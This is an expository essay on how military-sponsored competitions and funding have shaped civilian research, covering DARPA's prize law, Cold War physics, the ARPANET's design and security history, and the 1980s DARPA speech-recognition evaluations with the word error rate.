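# How military-sponsored competitions shape civilian AI research

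## What military-sponsored competitions are and what they could change

A military-sponsored competition is a contest in which a defense body sets a problem and scoring rules, then rewards the best entries with money, contracts or recognition. The best-known organizer is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the government founded in 1958 as ARPA to fund high-risk research for the military. Since the 1980s, defense agencies have held contests in speech recognition, driverless vehicles, robotics, software security and air combat. Many entrants are civilians working at universities, at small companies or on their own, and much of what they build is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses.

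Artificial intelligence research has long depended on military funding. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, describe the Department of Defense as arguably the field's first major investor, and put its 2024 request for AI research, development and testing at $1.8 billion. The spending is much easier to establish than whether the competitions it funds change what civilian researchers study or mostly reward work they would have done anyway.

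### Three kinds of contest

A prize contest pays only for results and is usually open to people who have no defense contract. An evaluation campaign is a recurring test in which research groups run their systems on the same unseen data and the organizers score them all with the same measure. The classic example is the tests used in speech research. Groups that do well gain mostly standing. If a research community keeps using the task, data and score to compare methods, they become a benchmark. An open call for proposals, which American defense agencies often issue as a Broad Agency Announcement, invites researchers to submit plans on stated topics. Reviewers judge the plans, and the agency funds the ones it selects.

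An open call is barely a contest, because the agency judges proposals before anyone has built anything. It normally leads to an ordinary grant, which supports research that someone has proposed, or a contract, which buys agreed work from a supplier. Either way, the agency bears most of the loss if the work fails. A prize shifts that loss to the entrants, most of whom spend time and money and receive nothing.

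Competitions help military sponsors reach people outside defense work. In 2013, DARPA's FANG Challenge offered $1 million for the best drivetrain design for an amphibious vehicle. More than 1,000 people in over 200 teams took part, many of them new to defense work, and a team of three won. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Implementation of Federal Prize Authority* (2014), DARPA judged that contracts, grants or cooperative agreements could not have reached such people well enough in under three months. Nobody ran the same project through a grant for comparison, but the number of participants alone makes DARPA's own judgment plausible.

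### The prize law

Congress gave DARPA the power to pay cash prizes in October 1999, in section 2374a of Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. DARPA (2006) reprinted the section in a report to Congress. Prizes could reward outstanding achievements in research, technology development and prototypes, as long as the Department of Defense might be able to use the results in its military missions. DARPA had to advertise each competition widely. It could spend no more than $10 million on prizes in a fiscal year, and any competition paying more than $1 million in cash needed approval from the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition. The agency paid its first prize in October 2005, awarding $2 million for a desert race of driverless vehicles from a budget line for land warfare technology.

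The military condition requires only that the technology have potential military use, which anything that senses, moves, communicates or computes can easily meet. It doesn't restrict entrants' motives, so a civilian can enter for purely civilian reasons. However, the organizer cannot spend the money on a research problem that has no conceivable military use, so the condition narrows the list of problems before anyone enters.

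Congress has since relaxed most of the terms. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, in 2006 it moved the authority from DARPA's director to the Pentagon's research chief and the acquisition heads of the armed services. In 2014 it replaced the yearly ceiling with a limit on each prize, and in 2017 it removed an expiry date that it had repeatedly extended. The law, now section 4025, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*, requires an under secretary to approve any prize worth more than $20 million and any competition paying more than $2 million in cash. Both thresholds doubled in December 2025.

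Two other amendments matter more for studying the competitions' effects. Since 2021 a prize may take the form of a procurement contract, which the law treats as competitively awarded, so a contest can end with the winner as a military supplier. In 2015 Congress dropped the regular report on prizes that this law had required, and it now requires notice only when a contract or similar agreement exceeds $20 million. The early contests therefore likely have a fuller official record than many later ones.

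Congress sometimes chooses the problem for a competition. In December 2023 it ordered a prize competition for technology that detects AI-generated content or embeds a mark of its origin. Newspapers, schools and election officials could also use such tools, but Congress defined the competition's purpose in terms of "warfighting requirements". In the defense bill for fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee proposed prize competitions in biotechnology under the same section.

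### How a contest could change a field

A field's research agenda consists of the problems its members think are worth working on and the results they count as progress. A contest can affect the first through the problem it sets and the second through the way it scores entries. In DARPA's Spectrum Challenge of 2013 and 2014, for example, teams had to keep radios communicating while other radios crowded the same frequencies, a problem that armies face in contested places and phone networks face everywhere. Ninety-four teams registered. At the preliminary event, the finalists used identical hardware so that only their algorithms differed, and the basic measure was how quickly a block of data crossed from one radio to another.

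The organizers ran two tournaments on this equipment. In the competitive tournament, two teams transmitted at the same time and each tried to get its file through the other's interference. In the cooperative tournament, three teams shared the channel and each had to deliver its file while disturbing the other two as little as possible. A team from Vanderbilt University won the competitive tournament and a team from Northeastern University won the cooperative one. Luck may have played a part, since this was a single event. But the physics of radio doesn't dictate either rule, and the organizers' choice of which to keep would have given a group that wanted to keep winning good reason to build either a radio that fights for the channel or one that shares it.

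Entry rules determine who can take part and on what terms. Entrants in the FANG Challenge had to use DARPA's design software, and the agency used data on how they worked with it in the next round of development, so the contestants also served as testers. Entry rules also include any safety conditions the organizer imposes. Teams may keep following those conditions in later work or stop when the event ends.

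Publication rules determine how widely the results spread. The 1999 law contains none, so the organizer decides. For the 2005 race, DARPA required a technical paper from each team and put the papers online. A rule like that can become a norm, a shared expectation about how people in the field work. It also makes spillover likely, meaning that a capability reaches people the funding wasn't meant for. These may include a rival's weapons designers as easily as a carmaker.

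The people and companies that come out of a competition outlast its other effects. A student who spends two years on a contest problem gains skills, friends and a view of what matters, and may take them to a defense contractor, a start-up or a professorship. Sponsors know this, and Widder and colleagues found that the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a Pentagon program that runs by open call, aims in part to train students "for the defense workforce". Founders and investors can use a good score as evidence that a product works, whoever the customer is.

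### Open publication and the budget line

American policy on publishing university research dates from September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The government had been using export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, and several scientific societies protested, Physics Today reported. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson had concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but little of it through universities and open publication.

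The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. Under the policy, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency can control federally funded work at universities and laboratories only by classifying it, and must decide whether to do so before awarding the money. However, other statutes may still impose restrictions, and agencies must periodically review their grants and contracts for possible classification, a requirement that Physics Today called a loophole. The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2008 and again in a later memo by Under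 Secretary Ashton Carter that the First Amendment Coalition quotes.

The directive suits open calls, which lead to the kinds of grants and contracts it covers, but it fits prize contests poorly. A team working at its own expense is not doing federally funded research, and a finished prototype looks more like development than research in the directive's sense. On that reading, openness in a prize contest depends mainly on the organizer's rules.

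Universities add their own rules. Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department. It requires by default that researchers be free to publish, but it allows restricted military work in semi-autonomous units and, by exception, in academic departments.

NSDD-189 protects both basic and applied research, but the Pentagon budgets for them separately. Category 6.1 is basic research, which the department defines as study aimed at greater knowledge without specific applications or products in mind. Category 6.2 is applied research, which is directed at a practical need. In 2022 the department accounted for 41.2 percent of federal spending on research and development. Basic and applied research together made up less than a tenth of the department's spending. Basic research received about a third as much as applied, which puts it below 2.5 percent of the department's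 total.

Many academics treat the line between basic and applied research as a moral one, and accept basic research (6.1) money while refusing work on weapons. Widder and colleagues doubt that the distinction can support this moral judgment. They searched 7,187 Pentagon documents from 2007 to 2023 and read selected funding calls closely. One call from the Army Research Office described artillery targeting as a possible use of laser sensing research. Another, for basic research, concerned an "Internet of Battlefield Things", and a Navy call on AI mixed the two categories without much distinction. The calls are good evidence of what sponsors hoped for but weaker evidence of what researchers did, because the study does not cover the funded projects. A professor may well borrow the sponsor's vocabulary for a proposal and go on with her own work.

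### Forman and Kevles

Historians of physics have argued about that last possibility for almost forty years, and theirs is the largest case available. In a lecture, the MIT historian David Kaiser (2020) describes Paul Forman's 1987 finding that American funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting on the eve of the Second World War. In 1949 defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for basic physics in universities. That count includes the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body that ran the nuclear weapons complex. By 1954 the share had risen to 98 percent, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between.

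Forman argued that money on this scale redirected physics. He held that physicists turned toward the devices and techniques their patrons wanted, above all in quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, and away from the fundamental questions they might otherwise have pursued. Stuart Leslie's 1993 book on MIT and Stanford agreed. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), Leslie wrote that in many disciplines "the military set the paradigm for postwar American science". He pointed to the new laboratories that universities ran for the armed forces, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defense.

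In *Cold war and hot physics*, Daniel Kevles rejects the conclusion that military funding distorted physics, though he accepts most of the facts behind it. He agrees that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But he argues that physics flourished under them, both in the branches close to weapons and electronics and in particle physics, which had little military use. In his view, the money enlarged the field and helped to define it. Calling this a distortion assumes that physicists would otherwise have pursued a truer physics.

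Forman compares military-funded physics with a physics that had generous support but no military purpose. Kevles compares it with physics without the military money, which would probably have been much smaller. Both can be right about the comparison they chose, and archival evidence can't settle which comparison is the proper one.

Later research has made the strong form of Forman's thesis harder to defend. Joan Lisa Bromberg (2006), in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, studied quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields Forman had written about, and found that scientists working on military devices were also pursuing fundamental questions. Her finding does not show how the field as a whole divided its time. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, draw on a wider range of disciplines and conclude that the source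 and scale of patronage did not determine results. For instance, military-funded interviews with Soviet refugees indicated that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wished to believe.

There is also evidence on the other side. Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics, a branch of physics, grew out of the hope in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. The evidence so far seems to best support a moderate position, that patrons strongly affected how large a field became and which topics grew fastest but had much less control over what scientists found.

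### The missing comparison

A contest changed a field only if the field would otherwise have developed differently, and nobody can observe how it would have developed. Effects on a field's size are easier to establish than effects on its topics. Kaiser shows that after 1945 the number of American physics doctorates rose twice as fast as the number in all fields combined, while people in their late twenties made up a shrinking share of the population. Demography cannot explain that rise, but deliberate policy can. Effects on topics are harder to establish because sponsors look for fields that are already promising. If DARPA announces a contest in an area that is about to grow quickly, the area will grow whether or not the contest has any effect.

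Harvard's plans for its physics department illustrate the difficulty. Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, found that in December 1944, before the Cold War money arrived, the physicist Edwin Kemble was already asking the university to expand in nuclear and solid-state physics because he thought the department's old specialty, spectroscopy, had reached diminishing returns. So the physicists already wanted to work in the fields the military later funded, which supports Kevles. But Kemble justified his plan by citing national safety and the prestige that physics had won in the war, so even this early plan was not free of military influence.

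Researchers can also influence sponsors. Widder and colleagues describe "mutual enlistment", in which officials write calls for proposals around what academics say is becoming possible, and academics then write proposals around those calls. One would expect a field's later work to match a contest's problem whether the sponsor or the researchers had set the direction.

The organizers' accounts need particular caution. DARPA's prize authority was due to expire in 2007, and its 2006 report went to the body that controlled that authority, so the agency had reason to describe its contest as a success. The figures in such reports for entries, costs and scores are probably sound, but the statements about what the contest caused are claims by an interested party.

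A better comparison is between applicants who just won an award and those who just missed one. The two groups are similar, so a gap that opens between them afterwards is hard to attribute to talent or a fashionable topic. This works where a sponsor scores many proposals and funds all those above a cutoff. It works poorly for a race with a single winner and worldwide publicity, because the losers and the researchers who only watched also learned from the race.

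## The internet: military research funded without a contest

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (called ARPA until 1972), funded the research that produced the internet without a prize, race or ranking. It picked researchers it already knew, gave them a problem and paid them for years to work on it. The project is the closest thing to a control case for the later contests. The comparison is flawed, though, because people study the project for its success, and one success is weak evidence of what steady funding usually achieves.

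### Chosen researchers and one round of bidding

In the late 1960s ARPA was paying for costly computers at about thirty sites and wanted researchers to share them. In O'Neill (1990), *An Interview with Vinton Cerf*, Cerf, who later helped to design the internet's protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data), recalled that AT&T suggested a direct line between every pair of machines. Thirty sites would have needed 435 lines, many of them crossing the country. ARPA instead turned to packet switching, in which computers cut messages into small addressed blocks that share the same lines. ARPA set this research agenda even though few academics had asked for it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet*, many disliked sharing and would have preferred ARPA to buy them new machines.

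The network, called the ARPANET, did involve one competition. In June 1968 ARPA invited companies to bid for the contract to build the network's switching computers. Cerf remembered twelve or fifteen bidders, and Bolt Beranek & Newman (BBN), a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, won. The bidding was closer to an open call than to a prize contest. Cerf, then a graduate student, had worked on a losing bid but joined the project anyway through Leonard Kleinrock, a UCLA professor whom ARPA was funding to measure the network. Four sites were online by the end of 1969 and 37 by 1973, according to Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019).

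The internet protocols began even less formally. Robert Kahn, who had moved from BBN to DARPA, was running programs to send packets by radio and satellite. Radio links lose packets, and the ARPANET's existing software assumed that packets arrived in order. Kahn described the problem to Cerf, who was by then teaching at Stanford, and Cerf had started working on it by June 1973, before he had a contract. Cerf told O'Neill that there had been nothing more formal than that.

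Success meant that the technology worked in settings the armed forces cared about. In a 1977 demonstration, a vehicle on a California freeway sent data by radio into the ARPANET, across a satellite network to London, and back to a computer in Los Angeles. The vehicle represented a unit fighting in Europe that needed a computer in the United States. In exercises with the Strategic Air Command, airborne radios reconnected pieces of a network after a simulated nuclear attack. The 18th Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg tried a networked program for planning how to load aircraft. It could redo a plan in thirty seconds, a task that had taken planners days with pencils, and Cerf believed the corps had adopted it for regular use. He said his students didn't necessarily think of their work in military terms and didn't have to. Several later founded or ran civilian networking companies.

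### Clark's list of goals

The best account of how the military purpose affected the design comes from David Clark, an MIT computer scientist and one of the internet's early architects. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, puts one aim above all others, which was to connect networks that already existed, starting with the ARPANET and DARPA's packet radio network. Below it he lists seven goals in order of importance:

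1. Communication continues even when networks or gateways (the switches that join networks) fail.
2. The internet supports several types of communication service.
3. It accommodates many kinds of network.
4. Different organizations can manage different parts of it.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Connecting a computer to it takes little effort.
7. It can account for the resources people use.

Clark wrote that a different order of goals would have led to an entirely different network. He said survival came first and accountability last because of the military setting. An army at war cares more about gathering whatever equipment it can find than about recording who used it. Designers working mainly for commercial customers "would clearly place these goals at the opposite end of the list". Accountability here means tracking usage, as a phone company does to send bills, rather than identifying attackers,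 though a network built to track usage would have had a start on identifying them.

The ranking affected where the internet keeps the record of which packets have arrived in a conversation between two computers. If the gateways keep that record, a failed gateway can destroy the conversation unless others hold copies. Clark and his colleagues kept it only in the two computers, an approach he called fate-sharing because the record disappears only when a computer that needs it fails too. Any number of gateways can then fail, and the conversation resumes once a path exists. But because the gateways have no record of the conversations passing through them, they cannot easily bill for them or restrain a computer that misbehaves. Clark conceded in 1988 that the design placed more trust in the attached computers, and in comments he added in 2013 he wrote that the architecture had no approach to dealing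 with the ones that abused that trust.

This is strong evidence that the sponsor's needs shaped the basic design of the technology. But Clark was writing fifteen years after the first proposal, and he presented his list as one view of the original objectives. He also noted that Cerf and Kahn's first paper treated accounting as important, so the priorities of the 1970s were probably less settled than they appear in his list. Survival did not always take priority either. Clark thought a single unified network might have withstood failures better, but the designers wanted to use the networks that already existed.

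The second goal might have been harder to meet through a contest. At first the designers expected one protocol, TCP, to handle everything by resending lost packets until all had arrived. That ruined digitized speech, which the military wanted for command teleconferences. A listener barely notices a short silence where a packet is missing, but waiting for the replacement breaks up the sentence. The designers split the protocol in two. The Internet Protocol (IP) only tries to deliver each packet, and TCP adds reliability for the uses that need it. A contest scored on complete delivery would have given entrants no reason to make that split, which became basic to the internet. The designers would also have struggled to write any scoring rule, since Clark reports that they found no useful formal way to describe performance.

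### How the protocols became open

The internet's openness came more from the habits of the people who built it than from any sponsor's rule. ARPA left the software for the connected computers largely to graduate students, who, Cerf recalled, expected some authority to appear and take over. In April 1969 one of them, Steve Crocker of UCLA, began circulating their working notes under the deliberately modest title "Request for Comments". Anyone involved could write a note or object to one. Larry Roberts, who ran the project at ARPA, sometimes rejected a design and made the students start again, but the notes stayed freely available. The series began 16 years before the 1985 policy on fundamental research, and engineers still publish the internet's standards in it.

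DARPA also spread the protocols by funding the University of California, Berkeley, to build them into its version of the Unix operating system, which many computer science departments already ran. The 1983 release included TCP/IP, so a department that installed it could join the internet without buying separate networking software. In 1989 Berkeley released the networking code separately, under terms that let companies use it in their products.

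The closest thing to a race in the internet's development was a rivalry with Xerox. Robert Metcalfe, who worked there, had joined the early discussions of TCP but grew tired of waiting for a large group to agree. He and a handful of colleagues built their own protocol and had it running first, but Xerox kept it secret. Cerf thought that if it hadn't, "we might all be using XNS instead of TCP". He had an obvious stake in the comparison, but TCP did prevail, and a contest that rewarded the first working system would have picked Xerox.

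The historian Janet Abbate points to a different influence, the telephone system. She told Xconomy that the internet's openness contrasted with AT&T's network, and that AT&T had fought in court and before regulators to keep other companies' devices off its lines, including a simple attachment that gave callers some privacy. DARPA's money let researchers build an alternative, but they also had civilian reasons for wanting one.

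Few institutions qualified to connect to the ARPANET. In 1981 the National Science Foundation gave $5 million to three universities and the Rand Corporation for CSNET, a network for computer science departments. In 1983 the ARPANET changed over to TCP/IP, and the military, worried by the network's growth, moved its own sites to a separate network, MILNET. The National Science Foundation then paid for NSFNET, whose fast backbone joined regional networks. DARPA closed the ARPANET in 1990, and commercial carriers took over the backbone's traffic in 1995. Civilian agencies and companies paid for much of the growth that made TCP/IP universal. *Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), written by several of the internet's builders, credits a partnership of government, industry and universities.

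### Trust among users and secrecy about encryption

In January 1972 computer scientists at a University of Colorado seminar debated whether the network should tell a computer who was trying to reach it. Peter Denning, who wanted this feature, later told Xconomy that most people in the room opposed it because they believed users had a right to anonymity. The danger of misuse seemed small, and David Walden of BBN said that if someone at one of the sites had misbehaved, others would have pointed it out and the person would have lost their job.

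Defense and intelligence agencies disagreed, and they got a network with encryption. *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017), by Quinn DuPont and Bradley Fidler, examines the private line interface, a device that BBN developed around 1973 to encrypt traffic between the ARPANET and a computer with sensitive data. Fidler told Xconomy that the system was working by 1976 but that, because of the timing, this classified work never influenced the civilian internet. According to the newsletter Keyed In's summary of DuPont and Fidler's explanation, the people building the civilian network left encryption out because it mattered little to them and made the network more complicated.

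Cerf confirms that secrecy played a part. He told Scientific American, in *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, that he had begun working with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a secure internet in 1975, but the only equipment that could encrypt the packets was classified. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) likewise describes cryptography as largely the NSA's domain until the 1970s.

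David Reed, another early protocol designer, made a more serious charge. In a post quoted by Boing Boing (2002), he wrote that he had been told the NSA warned DARPA against building any security into TCP/IP. Cerf's account of working with the agency fits poorly with a flat prohibition. *Designs for an Internet* (Clark, 2017) gives a milder, first-hand account, in which the designers took much of their early security advice from the NSA and were biased by it. The agency didn't trust networks to protect computers, so it wanted each computer to defend itself, and it dismissed any protection that was less than perfect. The designers concluded that their job was to deliver all traffic, including attacks.

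Some of the secret work later became public. According to CircleID (2019), specifications from an NSA-led secure networking program reached public standards, and internet engineers borrowed much of the work without credit.

### The Morris worm and CERT

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It attacked machines running Berkeley Unix and a related system from Sun Microsystems. It got in through flaws in their mail and user-lookup software, by guessing passwords, and through lists that let users of one machine into another without a password. Copies piled up until the machines slowed to a crawl. The commonly cited figure of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, was a rough guess made at the time. Many sites had the same weaknesses because Berkeley distributed its code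 freely, but this also meant they had the source code, which programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere used to write and share fixes within days.

Within weeks DARPA funded a permanent response team, the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the Pentagon also supported. Its staff collected reports of break-ins and software flaws, pressed manufacturers for repairs and published warnings. Governments, universities and companies in many countries later set up similar teams. CERT became a lasting part of the internet's safety culture, but DARPA created it only after an accident, nearly twenty years into the project. CERT's job was to handle incidents, so the internet's protocols stayed the same. In the 2010s DARPA returned to the problem of software flaws and used contests to address it.

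### Did military sponsorship make the internet insecure?

Critics often blame the internet's insecurity on its military origins. This charge is most convincing because the designers trusted the attached computers in order to put the network's survival first, and because state secrecy kept working encryption out of civilian hands. But the armed forces wanted security enough to build it for themselves, so a lack of interest from the sponsor doesn't explain the civilian internet's weakness.

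Encryption would also have prevented less than people tend to assume, because it only stops outsiders from reading or altering messages between parties who trust each other. As Clark points out, it doesn't protect a user whose correspondent is the attacker, and most people on today's internet deal with strangers. The Morris worm spread among machines that were allowed to contact one another, so encrypting their traffic would not have stopped it.

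Limited computing power explains much of the early internet's lack of encryption. Clark recalls that encryption was too demanding for the software of the time. Every computer would have needed special hardware, and everyone would have had to agree on one method. Cerf has given two accounts of the omission. In the Scientific American interview, he said that no practical unclassified system was ready when he and his colleagues standardized the protocols in 1978. In the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, he said he was in a hurry to build and test the network and didn't want to stop to add public-key encryption, which researchers had published in 1976. He also doubted that the early users, mostly students, would have looked after their keys, and thought the difficulty might have put people off the network. In the second account, the omission was partly his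 own choice, which neither the NSA nor DARPA forced on him.

The World Wide Web offers a rough test because Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN, a civilian physics laboratory. He also left security out. According to *Sir Tim Berners-Lee defends decision not to bake security into www* (2014), he said that making the Web too difficult might have kept it from catching on. The two cases aren't independent, since the Web ran on the internet and inherited its gaps, but Berners-Lee made the same trade-off for the same reason without a military sponsor.

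Later decisions kept some weaknesses in place long after the original constraints had gone. In 1982 a Request for Comments warned that a gateway could falsely claim to offer a route, causing other people's traffic to be lost, and advised programmers to "bear this in mind". Engineers later proposed that networks sign their route announcements cryptographically. According to Clark, signing achieves little until nearly every network does it, and the proposal also needed an authority that all countries would trust to vouch for the signatures. Several governments, including Russia's, refused to share such an authority with the United States.

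## Speech and language evaluations and the rise of benchmarks

DARPA funded early artificial intelligence by choosing researchers it trusted and supporting them for years. In the mid-1980s it began to hold evaluation campaigns in speech recognition. The format later spread through most of AI, and researchers still disagree about how much it narrowed the field.

### Grants without a test

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct the older funding system from archives and 45 interviews. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million, much of it for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. For about three decades Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT received two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing program, believed in funding people instead of projects, and by the early 1970s those people were helping ARPA plan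 its next projects.

Proposals had to state a military purpose. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, recalled that what he and his colleagues knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". DARPA's staff thought the researchers' military justifications were silly and wrote their own, which the researchers never saw.

The freedom left DARPA with little information about the work. According to a history the agency commissioned, program managers often lacked the expertise to assess it. Grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of a manager, who had to judge progress partly by how nervous a speaker looked.

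John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, was a harsher critic of speech recognition. In 1966 he produced a pessimistic report on machine translation for the National Academy of Sciences. In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

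DARPA made one more attempt at speech understanding from 1971 to 1976. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, the agency gave contracts to Carnegie Mellon, the System Development Corporation and BBN. The target was a program that could handle about 1,000 words with less than 10 percent semantic error, so mishearing a word didn't count as an error if the program still understood the request. Carnegie Mellon's program, HARPY, met the target in 1976. But the teams had built their programs for different subjects and sentences, so the results couldn't show whose method was better. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to the DARPA program manager Charles Wayne, blames Pierce's criticisms for a funding winter that lasted until the mid-1980s.

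### A shared task and one score

In 1985 Allen Sears, who managed DARPA's small speech budget, proposed a scheme that could answer Pierce. Researchers later named it the Common Task Framework. It works like this:

1. The sponsor picks a problem and reduces it to a task that a computer can score, such as transcribing recorded sentences.
2. An organizer collects examples, gives some to every team for training and keeps the rest hidden.
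3. Each team runs its finished program on the hidden examples and hands in the output.
4. The organizer compares all the outputs with the right answers and gives each team the same kind of score.
5. The teams meet, explain their methods to one another and prepare for the next round.

The fifth step matters as much as the scoring because losing teams learn the winner's method. In a conference abstract (AAAS, 2011), the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that the scheme began as protection against fraud but turned out to be a very effective way to share technical knowledge. He thought its most important effects might be easier entry for newcomers and faster communication.

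Church gives most of the credit to Wayne, who he says restarted the funding with an idea immune to glamour and deceit. He argues that no other sort of program could have won funding in America at the time. Koch and Peterson credit Sears with the idea and Wayne, who had just come from the National Security Agency, with organizing the first contest in 1987. But in DARPA's workshop proceedings, *Speech Recognition* (1987), the organizer Lee Baumann names Sears as program manager that March, and a timeline by Olive (2006) places Wayne after him. Sears therefore probably ran the first trial, and Wayne turned it into a lasting program.

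The sources also differ on the reward. Koch and Peterson write that the winner would get the grant. Baumann described the March 1987 test as a dress rehearsal for teams reporting on a year of DARPA-sponsored work. According to a summary of Liberman and Wayne's 2020 review of the program, *Human Language Technology*, by AAAI, the main professional society for AI, DARPA succeeded through ambitious numerical targets, the common task and strong multiyear funding. So DARPA kept providing steady funding after it began to score results, and it is hard to separate the effects of the funding from those of the scoring.

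### The naval test of 1987

The first test was part of Strategic Computing, DARPA's large AI program of the 1980s. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the civilian agency that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, describes it in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. Texas Instruments recorded people reading sentences about managing a naval fleet, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words that included PACFLT, for the Pacific Fleet. NBS set aside about half of the recordings for testing and chose 100 sentences for each of two kinds of system.

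DARPA chose the problem, and the contestants influenced how it was tested. BBN wrote the sentences and wanted speakers who had finished recording all their training material. Carnegie Mellon asked for sentences that took less than six seconds to read. Several laboratories discussed the draft rules with Pallett in 1986, and each team could still use its own scoring software in March 1987.

The test data were also less hidden than the scheme required. Neither team had heard the test recordings, but both had the full list of written sentences. In some cases they had fitted their grammars, the rules about which words could follow which, to that list. Pallett banned teams from tuning a system on the test recordings but let them rerun the recordings to compare techniques. He warned that enough reruns would amount to training on the test data.

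Visitors also read sentences aloud at both laboratories to imitate a live demonstration. The computers recognized only three to five sentences in half an hour. The remaining rules covered matters such as microphones and background noise. They protected the measurement rather than safety, since a transcription system this slow posed little danger. The ban on tuning to the test continued after the program ended and became a basic norm of machine learning.

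### Word error rate

After the first test, NBS wrote common scoring software that borrowed from the teams' own. Pallett, in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, explains the method, which counts three kinds of mistake. In a substitution the program writes the wrong word, in a deletion it misses a word, and in an insertion it adds one that nobody said. The word error rate is the sum of the three divided by the number of words the speaker actually said:

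word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose an officer says "show all ships in the Bering Strait" and the program writes "show ships in the Bering state now". The software lines up the two sentences in the way that costs least:

| Spoken | Written | Result |
|---|---|---|
| show | show | correct |
| all | (nothing) | deletion |
| ships | ships | correct |
| in | in | correct |
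| the | the | correct |
| Bering | Bering | correct |
| Strait | state | substitution |
| (nothing) | now | insertion |

The speaker said seven words and the program made three errors, so the word error rate is 3/7, or about 43 percent. The program got five of the seven words right, or about 71 percent. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because the extra word counts as an error without replacing a spoken word. With enough extra words, the error rate can exceed 100 percent.

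The score weights all words equally. In the example, omitting the name of the strait counts the same as adding "now", though only the omission would confuse the officer. A program that transcribes "isn't" as "is not" keeps the meaning, but the score counts two errors, a substitution and an insertion.

The alignment can also hide errors. Pallett reports a simulation in which a researcher named Hunt scored the output of a very bad recognizer. The recognizer had missed 26.9 percent of the words, but the scoring method reported 0.16 percent because it paired missed words with unrelated extra words and counted them as substitutions. But the method was nearly exact for output as good as the best of October 1987, which had 96 percent of words correct.

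### The statistical system's victory

Carnegie Mellon's 1987 system, ANGEL, relied on rules. It labeled the sounds in a recording and matched the labels against a dictionary of pronunciations. More than 150 handwritten rules expanded the dictionary, for example by allowing "Columbia" to have three syllables as well as four. BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as the output of a chain of hidden states. Engineers estimate from recordings how often one state follows another and which sounds each tends to produce. The program then searches for the words most likely to have produced a new recording.

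According to Koch and Peterson, BBN's system narrowly beat the rule-based one in 1987 and won decisively in 1988, when five more teams joined. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told them that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson conclude that two rounds of testing settled a question that years of debate had not.

Pallett's notes show that the first round was a poor experiment. BBN's system had trained on the voices of the four people who read its test sentences. Carnegie Mellon's ANGEL had to transcribe a different set of sentences read by ten speakers it had not trained on, which is harder, and its results were reported about a month after BBN's. NBS did not give both kinds of system the same 300 sentences, from 12 speakers, until June 1988. The scores also depended heavily on the grammar a team imposed. The best results in October 1987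 were about 96 percent of words correct, but without a grammar the figure could fall to about 20 percent.

Carnegie Mellon's change of method is better evidence of the influence of DARPA's contest. In April 1988 it reported results for a new system, SPHINX, which used hidden Markov models and recognized speech from people it had not been trained on. The laboratory most committed to rule-based methods had switched to statistical ones within about a year of the first test. But the contest may only have hastened the change. IBM's speech group, led by Frederick Jelinek since 1972, had published its statistical methods by 1983. Koch and Peterson add that earlier computers had been too weak, and digital recordings too scarce, to train such models well.

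The wider field of computational linguistics also turned to statistical methods. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that the field's main conference had very few statistical papers in 1990, but that a decade later almost all its papers were statistical. In slides from 2005 that the Saras Institute published, the speech researcher Joseph Mariani noted that speech recognition had improved greatly, but that knowledge of how people recognize speech, which the scores did not measure, had grown much less.

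### Text, translation and vision

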